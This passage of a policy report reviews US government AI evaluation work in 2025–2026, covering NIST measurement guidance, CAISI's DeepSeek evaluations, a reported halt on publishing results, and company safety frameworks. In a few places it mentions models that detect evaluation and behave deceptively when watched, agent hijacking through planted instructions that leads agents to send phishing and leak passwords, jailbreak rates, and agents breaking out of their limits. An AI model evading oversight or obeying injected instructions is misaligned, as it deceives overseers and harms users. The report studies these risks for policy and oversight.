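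log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*, with *d* ~ Normal(0, σ²).

The system's ability, *a*, is the same for every question, but the difficulty, *d*, varies. The evaluator assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve centered on zero with a spread of σ. A system with an ability of 1 answers a question of average difficulty (*d* = 0) correctly 73 percent of the time, a hard one (*d* = 2) 27 percent of the time and an easy one (*d* = −2) 95 percent of the time. If these three kinds of question were equally common, its generalized accuracy would be the average of those percentages, 65 percent.

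Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on the answers of 22 leading language models to three well-known benchmarks. It gave scores close to the simple averages, with narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than the other methods. The margins are narrower because the method makes extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, and they are misleading if those assumptions are wrong. Evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, and NIST counts this as a further benefit because it can expose a badly designed benchmark.

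The estimates of difficulty bear on a weak point in the misuse draft, its reliance on experts to pick a proxy task that is easy enough. One of the three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, consists of hard science questions that their writers had labeled by difficulty. The labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. They might be wrong for people too, but the more natural reading is that different things are hard for people and models, which makes relying on experts' judgment risky.

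The method also separates mistakes a model makes consistently from mistakes it makes only some of the time. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83 percent. On word problems about simple tables, the models mostly got a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. When judging whether an argument was logically valid, they varied more on each question. In the extreme case, one model always solves 83 of 100 problems and never solves the rest, while another has an 83 percent chance of solving each problem. A second attempt doesn't help the first model but raises the second model's chance of solving a given problem at least once to 97 percent. An attacker who can retry and check the answers would therefore get more from the second model, but a developer couldn't tell from the average score which of the two it had built.

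### Watching systems in use

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) covers AI systems after release. Tests before release take place under controlled conditions, but people then use the system in ways the testers did not imagine. A model can also give different answers to the same request, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

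In April and May 2025, before it was renamed, the center held three online workshops with 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI consortium. (Those figures add up to 216, but Rao and colleagues elsewhere give a total of more than 250.) Staff also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and following citations to find the rest. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme. To draft the categories, staff had asked three AI models to classify the first papers, then revised the results themselves and with help from the workshops.

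This is a reasonable way to find out what practitioners worry about, but it cannot establish how common each problem is. The center did not record the workshops, so the quotations come from near-verbatim notes, and the speakers are anonymous. In the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 24 as working for companies that provide computing power or host models, though people could choose more than one role. The literature review stopped in June 2025, nine months before publication.

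| Kind of monitoring | What an organization watches | An obstacle that participants or papers described |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few trustworthy correct answers to compare with live output |
| Operations | Speed, downtime and other matters of service | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people use the system and react to it | Little research on how people and systems change each other |
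| Security | Attacks and misuse | Systems that may behave deceptively when watched |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and company policies | Many organizations don't track violations of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Nobody can easily follow what becomes of published weights |

Other gaps affect all six kinds of monitoring. Participants wanted trusted standards for methods and tools and said none existed. They also said companies had little incentive to report incidents, and according to a source that Rao and colleagues cite, every incident database applies its own criteria. Monitoring also costs money and can intrude on privacy. Logs of users' activity may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent.

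Several of these gaps are in areas where the misuse draft had given advice, namely monitoring, responding to misuse and reporting it. Workshop participants asked how to balance automated and human checks, who was responsible for fixing a problem, and where to report a model's bad behavior as distinct from an ordinary software flaw. One attendee said it was unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly. Others wanted "deviation thresholds", levels of change in performance that would trigger a review or a correction. Rao and colleagues recorded all of these as gaps or open questions and recommended no answers.

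The center took its list of workshop roles, such as hosting platforms and third-party evaluators, from Section 3 of the misuse draft (NIST AI 800-1), which the report cites in a footnote. According to a note on the title page, four of the eight people who wrote the report had since left NIST.

NIST took up one of the gaps in May 2026, when it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency then planned to update its main guide to responding to computer security incidents, and perhaps to add a part on misuse and malfunction. It also planned to study what organizations should log so that investigators can work out what an AI system did.

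### The international network changes its name

Other governments also moved toward measurement. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In their mission statement, the members promised to advance AI safety, help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI, and "suggest solutions" to reduce the harm.

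In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It does not mention the Trump administration's dislike of the word "safety", which may or may not have played a part. Britain had its own reasons to be comfortable with a new name, since it had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

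The network's members met again in Seoul to work on shared methods, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, and their guidance appeared in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds openly on the draft of NIST AI 800-2 and is meant for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It adds, for instance, that evaluators should always score answers in the same way but may need to prompt each model differently to find the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak.

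The document leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. It also excludes safeguard testing, tests of AI agents, expert assessment, and studies of how much a model helps a person. These are most of the methods the misuse draft relied on for its strongest evidence, although later guidance may cover them.

### How to measure, or what to do

When the Commerce Department released the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, it said the guidance would help developers "evaluate and mitigate" risks. The later documents are mostly about evaluation.

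| Document | Advice on measuring | Advice on acting on the result |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 (second draft) | Detailed, for misuse: threat profiles, proxy tasks, red teams, uplift studies | Add safeguards, modify or delay the release, watch for misuse; no limit on acceptable risk |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Detailed, for automated benchmarks | State the uncertainty and keep claims within what the test covered |
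| NIST AI 800-3 | A choice of two quantities, and methods for estimating each | Left to the evaluator and the reader |
| NIST AI 800-4 | A list of unsolved problems | A record of experts asking this question |

The difference matters most when a test result is close to a limit. OpenAI's o1 scored 45 percent on the US institute's 40 hacking challenges, and the range for its generalized accuracy is about 30 to about 60 percent. Suppose OpenAI had decided in advance to hold back any model that could solve more than half of all such challenges. It could release o1 if it compared the limit with the score, but would have to hold it back if it compared the limit with the top of the range.

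An evaluator can use NIST AI 800-3 to calculate that range correctly, and can narrow it by setting more challenges. A set of about 380 would reduce the margin to 5 points. But statistics can't settle the choice between the two rules, which depends on whether a needless delay is worse than a dangerous release. The first misuse draft leaned toward caution, the second was less explicit, and none of the later documents addresses the question.

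### Durability and the harder question

The measurement work is likely to last longer than the misuse guidance because governments can use the same method while disagreeing about how much risk to accept. The Trump administration published all three documents after removing "safety" from the center's name, and nine other members of the international network adopted much of the draft on benchmarks within six months. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already creates a use for such methods by requiring evidence that evaluations are valid and reproducible. The statistical methods also go out of date more slowly than the misuse draft's tests, because the formula for a standard error is the same for any model.

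This argument is strongest for NIST AI 800-3. NIST AI 800-2 will need revising as benchmarks become too easy to distinguish between the best models, and NIST AI 800-4 records what experts found difficult in spring 2025.

Another argument for measuring first is that a developer cannot apply a limit to a quantity nobody can estimate, as the range from 30 to 60 percent illustrates. The trade association SIIA had made a similar point about the misuse draft, and the later documents are consistent with NIST having agreed.

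The argument against this is that companies release models without waiting for the science. Each release requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, and a company without guidance will make that decision under commercial pressure. Better statistics will not determine that limit either. With face recognition, NIST could leave the limit to others because the police force or border agency that buys the software can choose its own threshold and take responsibility for it, whereas with misuse the company selling the model makes that choice.

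Concentrating on measurement can also distort which risks get attention. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warned that automated grading favors abilities that a computer can easily score, and advised evaluators to check automated grades against human ones. Workshop participants gave the center a similar warning about the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where it is easiest to look. For example, multiple-choice science questions are easy to grade, but it may matter more whether a chatbot's repeated encouragement would keep a frustrated amateur working on a dangerous project, which is very hard to grade.

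NIST has sometimes told developers what to do. In the autumn of 2026 it joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing, including shutting down the behavior, confirming containment before the agents resume work and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Some of these practices are burdensome, but they apply after something has gone wrong, when hardly anyone disputes that the developer should act. The disputed decision is whether to release a model whose tests are worrying but inconclusive, and NIST's most detailed advice on that is still the unfinished draft of January 2025.

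## Government testing of models and the limits on publishing results

Outsiders can check a government test of an AI model only as far as the government publishes it. They can calculate a margin of error from the score and the number of questions, such as the 13 of 40 hacking challenges that Claude solved in 2024. With a description of the prompts, tools and computing budget, another laboratory can run a similar test to see whether the result holds. Publishing the questions would let the laboratory repeat the test exactly, but developers could then train their models on them. In its face recognition tests, NIST withholds the photographs but publishes the error rates.

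The center has not published most of its testing of advanced AI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's list of the center's publications that June included far fewer reports on particular models. These were mainly the two joint reports of 2024, on Claude and o1, and two evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

### Two evaluations of DeepSeek

The AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, and the first appeared on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other agencies.

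The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20 percent more tasks. One American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.

The differences in security were much larger. The center tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many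 misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) featured the phrase prominently. Even if every number in the report is right, its focus on DeepSeek is open to criticism, because American models appeared mainly for comparison. A company choosing between suppliers could find a full report on DeepSeek's weaknesses but nothing comparable on most American products.

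Publicly known jailbreaks had usually worked on Claude in the American tests of 2024. The gap of 94 to 8 percent may therefore reflect which technique the testers used, and when, as much as any difference between the two countries' models. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, while only one of the four American models, gpt-oss, had published weights. Since an attacker can train the refusals out of a downloaded model, its jailbreak rate matters more to a business that builds a product on it than to an estimate of misuse risk.

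The second evaluation came out on 1 May 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. The table shows the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro was clearly behind Opus 4.6 and gives the average for the other six.

| | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
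| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Average of the other six | 92% | 87% | 85% | 88% |
| Estimated overall ability | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

The last row comes from an equation related to the one in NIST AI 800-3. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

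DeepSeek rated V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both could be accurate, because V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 on the six benchmarks averaged in the table. DeepSeek may have trained it toward well-known tests, or those tests may be too easy to separate strong models, since all four models scored 90 percent or more on the three mathematics sets. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, which guards against picking ones that make a rival look bad. Two of them, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, used tasks that were not public.

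The size of the gap still depends on how CAISI combined the scores. It gave each field equal weight, so the single set of abstract puzzles counted as much as all three mathematics sets together. The three benchmarks on which V4 Pro trailed carried half the weight, rather than the third they would have carried if all nine benchmarks had counted equally. CAISI also gave no margin of error for the eight-month gap, and it estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only part of the test.

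CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost only with that of GPT-5.4 mini, because no other American model was both good enough and cheap enough per token (the unit of text that companies charge for). V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. DeepSeek charged over twice as much as OpenAI for fresh input but less for output, so the cheaper model varied with the task. The center published this result even though it did not fit Lutnick's earlier claim that "American AI dominates", which is some evidence that its staff were reporting what they found.

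Readers can make these criticisms because CAISI disclosed the weights, prices, computing budgets and the partly estimated score. They could not repeat PortBench, though CAISI promised to fully describe it and the statistical method later.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to set up a system for testing advanced models. They were the secretary of the treasury; the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary), acting through the director of the NSA; and the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

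Their first task was to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War.

The second task was to create a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether an unfinished model was likely to be covered. The developer could also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the two would choose together. The order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

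The three officials designing this system must consult the secretary of commerce, through NIST's director. But NIST is not among those the NSA's director consults before designating a model. Biden's 2024 memorandum had already given classified cyber testing to the NSA and unclassified testing to the institute, so the division of labor was in some ways old. The new system added a classified test that determines which models receive special treatment.

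The order left the rest of NIST's work formally intact. It covers only cyber abilities, so it does not affect CAISI's tests for biological and chemical dangers, and it preserves agencies' legal authority. It does not mention CAISI or its agreements with companies, and it does not instruct anyone to stop publishing. It says only that officials will share the new assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and it gives the public no right to see them.

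### The reported halt

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials reportedly included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The sources linked the pause to worries that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and sharing results with other agencies.

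The sources also described a dispute inside the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the *Journal* that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", without confirming or denying the instruction. Five weeks earlier, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding advanced AI, as quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

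Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Budd, 2026). He praised the DeepSeek evaluations for steering American businesses away from unsafe models, and argued that open findings help the whole field of AI testing. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was valuable and wanted the two bodies to work together. The request is worded more firmly in the title of *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) than in the letter.

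Budd's letter is good evidence that a member of the president's party disliked the reported halt, but it does not independently confirm the halt because his source was the *Journal* article. He also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments. The text is less clear, since the decision it gives the director seems to be about which models are covered. His office posted no reply with the letter.

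By November the pause seemed to be continuing. The Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). It also reported that members of Congress had begun asking in August about the missing reports, and that the White House had not answered specific questions about the center. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

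| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The NSA's director decides which models are covered | The text of the order |
| Officials told the center to pause its public reports | Unnamed sources in the *Journal*, which Budd cited |
| Cairncross was one of those officials | The same unnamed sources |
| The center stopped publishing | The Associated Press, which stated it as fact |
| The center's officials received a request to report to a White House office | Two anonymous former officials |
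| Fear of misuse prompted the pause | Unnamed sources, with no official explanation |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that in May, before the order, the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website describing the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had not explained why.

The missing documents are the center's own reports on how particular models performed, so "stopped publishing its research" is too broad a description. In August, NIST's list of updates still included the first DeepSeek evaluation, so the agency had not withdrawn its earlier work. On 24 November, NIST asked for comments on the center's draft about measuring uplift.

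Some results reached the public through a company. On 28 October Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the center. Each question could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best was right about 67 percent of the time. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use. Scale's researchers did not find the additional refusals they had expected where the risk was high and the benefit low.

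This is useful information about misuse, and the partnership behind it dates from February 2025, so it wasn't a way around the pause. But some of the companies whose models Scale tests are also its customers, a conflict of interest that a government laboratory publishing its own scores does not have.

### Joint guidance on a different subject

On 16 October 2026 the center published its first joint guidance with security agencies on AI risk since the reported halt. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) groups ten practices into five stages, from preparation to reporting. CAISSI, CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center wrote it, and NSA (2026) announced it separately. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

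The practices are voluntary. NIST said it based them on the Action Plan's recommendation to build AI into existing methods of incident response, according to ExecutiveGov. The passage that Raunak and Cihon quoted in their presentation instructs NIST to take the lead and work with the AI and cybersecurity industries, but it places no duty on companies.

The newer document covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. This excludes deliberate misuse, the only subject of the draft NIST AI 800-1. A developer with both documents would have advice on each danger, but only the newer one is final.

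The agencies also finished the practices quickly. NIST held its workshop on AI incidents in May, and MeriTalk described a separate document on agents' unintended actions as one of the next steps. Version 1.0 came out five months later, with feedback from a task group of NIST's consortium. The speed suggests that the administration did not object to voluntary advice on AI risk in itself. A run of incidents involving agents gave this subject an urgency that the misuse draft lacked.

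The tenth practice asks companies to publicly share information about incidents. The center was asking for this while, according to the Associated Press, it was no longer publishing its own findings about the companies' models.

### What secrecy protects

The strongest reason for classified testing is that the government knows things it cannot safely publish. To test whether a model would help a foreign intelligence service break into a power grid, testers need to know how such services operate and which flaws the grid's owners have not yet fixed. A public test built on that knowledge would help attackers. NIST could do unclassified work for years without learning any of this, so the NSA's involvement can make a test more realistic.

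Secrecy also keeps the test questions out of training data, and V4 Pro's results show how differently a model can perform on less familiar tests. Companies share their unreleased models voluntarily, so confidentiality may persuade some of them to provide more. For this reason, the order promises to protect trade secrets and limit disclosure.

However, outsiders cannot tell whether a classified test is any good. If CAISI had classified its work on V4 Pro, the public might have heard that China was eight months behind without learning that three benchmarks carried half the weight. A classified threshold for hacking ability could likewise be so low that it caught ordinary programming assistants or so high that it missed dangerous models, and independent researchers would have no data to challenge it.

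The NSA also has a stake, since it collects foreign intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws. A model that finds such flaws is therefore useful to it as well as dangerous. Outside cryptographers could find the weakness in the NSA's random number generator only because NIST had published the method.

Political pressure is another risk. Critics told the Associated Press that the center's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the White House could bring the center more prominence and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Both groups may be right. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests had already undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee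 AI risks. Publishing results makes distorted ones easier to catch, but it does not remove political pressure, as the selection of DeepSeek shows.

Much of the information that secrecy protects is in the test questions, which an agency can withhold while publishing the scores, as NIST does with face recognition. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST launched a similar testing program in July, using data that other people cannot obtain. Once a model is on sale, attackers can learn little from a score for its general hacking ability that they could not discover by using the model. If a result points to a specific weakness, the government can tell the developer first and publish later, as the institutes did with Claude in 2024.

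Some tests will depend so heavily on classified intelligence that even the scores must stay secret. A second, security-cleared team from the Energy Department's laboratories or from Britain could repeat those tests and announce whether it agreed. This is a weaker check than open publication because the public would still have to rely on trust, though in two governments or agencies instead of one. Executive Order 14409 does not require a second team, but its text does not prevent the NSA from inviting one.

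## What effect voluntary guidance has on AI developers

No published study appears to have tested whether NIST AI 800-1 changed what any developer does. Such a study would be hard to run because a company that writes threat profiles might have written them without the guidance, and NIST does not track who follows its advice. The best available evidence concerns two sets of public promises that companies made to governments, one to the White House in 2023 and the other at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A promise should have more effect than guidance because the company puts its name to it. If companies keep these promises poorly, they are unlikely to follow draft guidance any better.

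### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden White House, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect the weights and report on what the models could do. Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items taken from the commitments' wording. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every item, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their coauthors.

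The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the NIST draft is strictest. The average for that commitment is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 23 percent in its table. Palantir accounts for the difference, because in the text the researchers list it among the companies that scored zero, but in the table they give it full marks.

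These scores measure what companies have published about themselves. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero, even though it can be sensible not to disclose security measures. Other companies got points they had hardly earned. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company that made no audio or image models could get all four points for labeling AI-generated audio and images without doing anything. Those four points, out of a possible 30, equal Apple's total score of 13 percent.

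The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before July 2023. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Commercial interest explains some of the good results. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models.

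NIST did have a visible effect on two of the items. All 16 companies got the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the AI Safety Institute's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the institute. Giving government testers access to an unreleased model is a bigger commitment than joining a consortium, so the agreements are better evidence that a voluntary arrangement can change what a company does.

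### The frameworks that followed Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks for managing the dangers of their models. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with such a framework that September and 13 others that had promised to publish one by February 2025. When the nonprofit SaferAI later collected the frameworks for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it found 12. Six signatories had not published one, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, which had not signed.

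This is better evidence of an effect than the White House scores because it allows comparison over time and, roughly, with companies that made no promise. It is still weak, since the companies most willing to write a framework were probably also the most willing to make the promise. The European Union's AI Act also gave large developers a legal reason to write a framework during the same period.

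Most companies promised little in their frameworks. SaferAI scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall reflects what companies chose to promise.

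SaferAI scored only the texts of the companies' frameworks, so a firm "we will" earned more than "we may consider", whatever the company did in practice. Its results therefore differ from those of AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers other evidence. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while SaferAI gave them 20 and 21 percent. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that came third.

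Companies sometimes changed or ignored their own frameworks. According to SaferAI, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports test results, although its framework promised to share such results. The draft framework had also set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published a month after the release, left the thresholds out.

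### Comparing the frameworks with the draft

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three came before the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, and Anthropic's came before the executive order that called for the draft. The institute therefore cannot have influenced the original frameworks. Where the draft resembles them, the companies may have influenced the institute, or both may have drawn on the same outside experts. The institute could have influenced later versions, but the changes that SaferAI traced show no sign of having come from the draft.

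The table compares the second draft with the three companies' frameworks as SaferAI described them.

| | NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Anthropic (May 2025) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What calls for stronger safeguards | Expected abilities, with no fixed trigger | Capability thresholds | Capability thresholds | Capability thresholds |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The developer, within its own tolerances | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Company leaders, though the board can reverse their decisions | An unnamed "governance function" |
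| Outside checks | Independence is one factor in choosing a red team | Roughly yearly review of whether the company followed its procedures | Outside tests of safeguards, if the company considers them necessary | Optional advice |
| What the public learns | Test methods and results, safeguards, and how the company decides on releases | Summaries of evaluations | The scope of testing and the reasons for major releases | No promise to publish test results |

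The companies' frameworks are stricter than the institute's draft about when a company must act, because they name a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. They also cover the danger that a model escapes human control, which the draft leaves out. The draft is more thorough about attackers, and only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios that resemble its threat profiles. The draft also covers everyday harms, such as sexual images of real people, while the frameworks concentrate on catastrophes. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

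Since 2025 the draft and some developers' frameworks have shared the weakness of judging a model by comparison with what is already available. If every developer does this, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. The institute limited its guidance to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that of existing technology. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release by comparing its model's risk with that of competitors' models. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. Both companies had a commercial reason to write these provisions regardless of NIST's guidance.

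Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this is that if a rival is a month behind and carries on, a pause by one company delays the danger by about a month and leaves the less careful company in front. But several companies are usually close together, so a pledge with this exception would seldom apply. To Anthropic's credit, SaferAI noted that the company explained the change publicly at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind when they weakened their frameworks.

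Anthropic abandoned a pledge that was close to the draft's advice to halt development when a company cannot protect its model from theft. Even a final version of the draft could not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pledge, because the guidance is voluntary.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

State laws could give voluntary guidance legal force. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies its main duties to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Each must publish a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to the official digest, as reproduced by CalMatters.

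A company has to describe its approach to standards but doesn't have to adopt any particular one. But according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it must comply with the framework it publishes. The fine for breaking that framework is up to $1 million per violation, and SaferAI considers it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Illinois's SB 315 contains the same language about standards and best practices, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely mirrors both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's law therefore probably has a similar clause, although a law firm's comparison is weaker evidence than the text of the New York law.

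A draft that NIST never finished probably doesn't count as a national standard on its own. The federal government sometimes uses "standard" broadly enough to include guidelines, but a document published for comment is only a proposal. The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST finished, is a much stronger candidate. The case for calling the draft a best practice is slightly better, since NIST announced the second version as a set of "voluntary best practices". But an "industry-consensus" best practice requires the industry to agree, and the companies that commented disagreed with parts of the text.

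A company could make the draft's recommendations enforceable by putting them into its own framework. If a developer wrote that it would prepare threat profiles before training, as Practice 1.2 of the draft recommends, and then trained a model without them, California could fine it for breaking its published framework, even if NIST had not finished the document. Because the state's law punishes broken promises without saying what a company must promise, companies have a reason to leave such promises out, or to write "may" instead of "will".

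The Illinois law goes further by requiring an annual independent audit. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These standards cover how to conduct an audit, so they don't specify how much testing a dangerous model needs.

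TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the law would require subjective judgments about safety "without established national standards", the Daily Herald reported. TechNet had an interest in weakening the law, but the complaint is fair, and it shows a drawback of leaving NIST's draft unfinished. In 2024, the trade association SIIA worried that lawmakers would adopt NIST's advice before the science was ready. Two years later, a state had written an audit law, and NIST's misuse guidance was still not final. The draft's 36 suggested records would have made a good starting list for auditors, who may still use them but don't have to.

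The law firm MS Law Group says that companies may also satisfy the Illinois law by complying with "equivalent" federal standards. If so, voluntary guidance would be hard to count as equivalent, since it imposes no duty for a company to meet. A future federal law or a mandatory NIST standard would fit much better.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding" but adds no regulatory requirements. That day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

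The Accord fills a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

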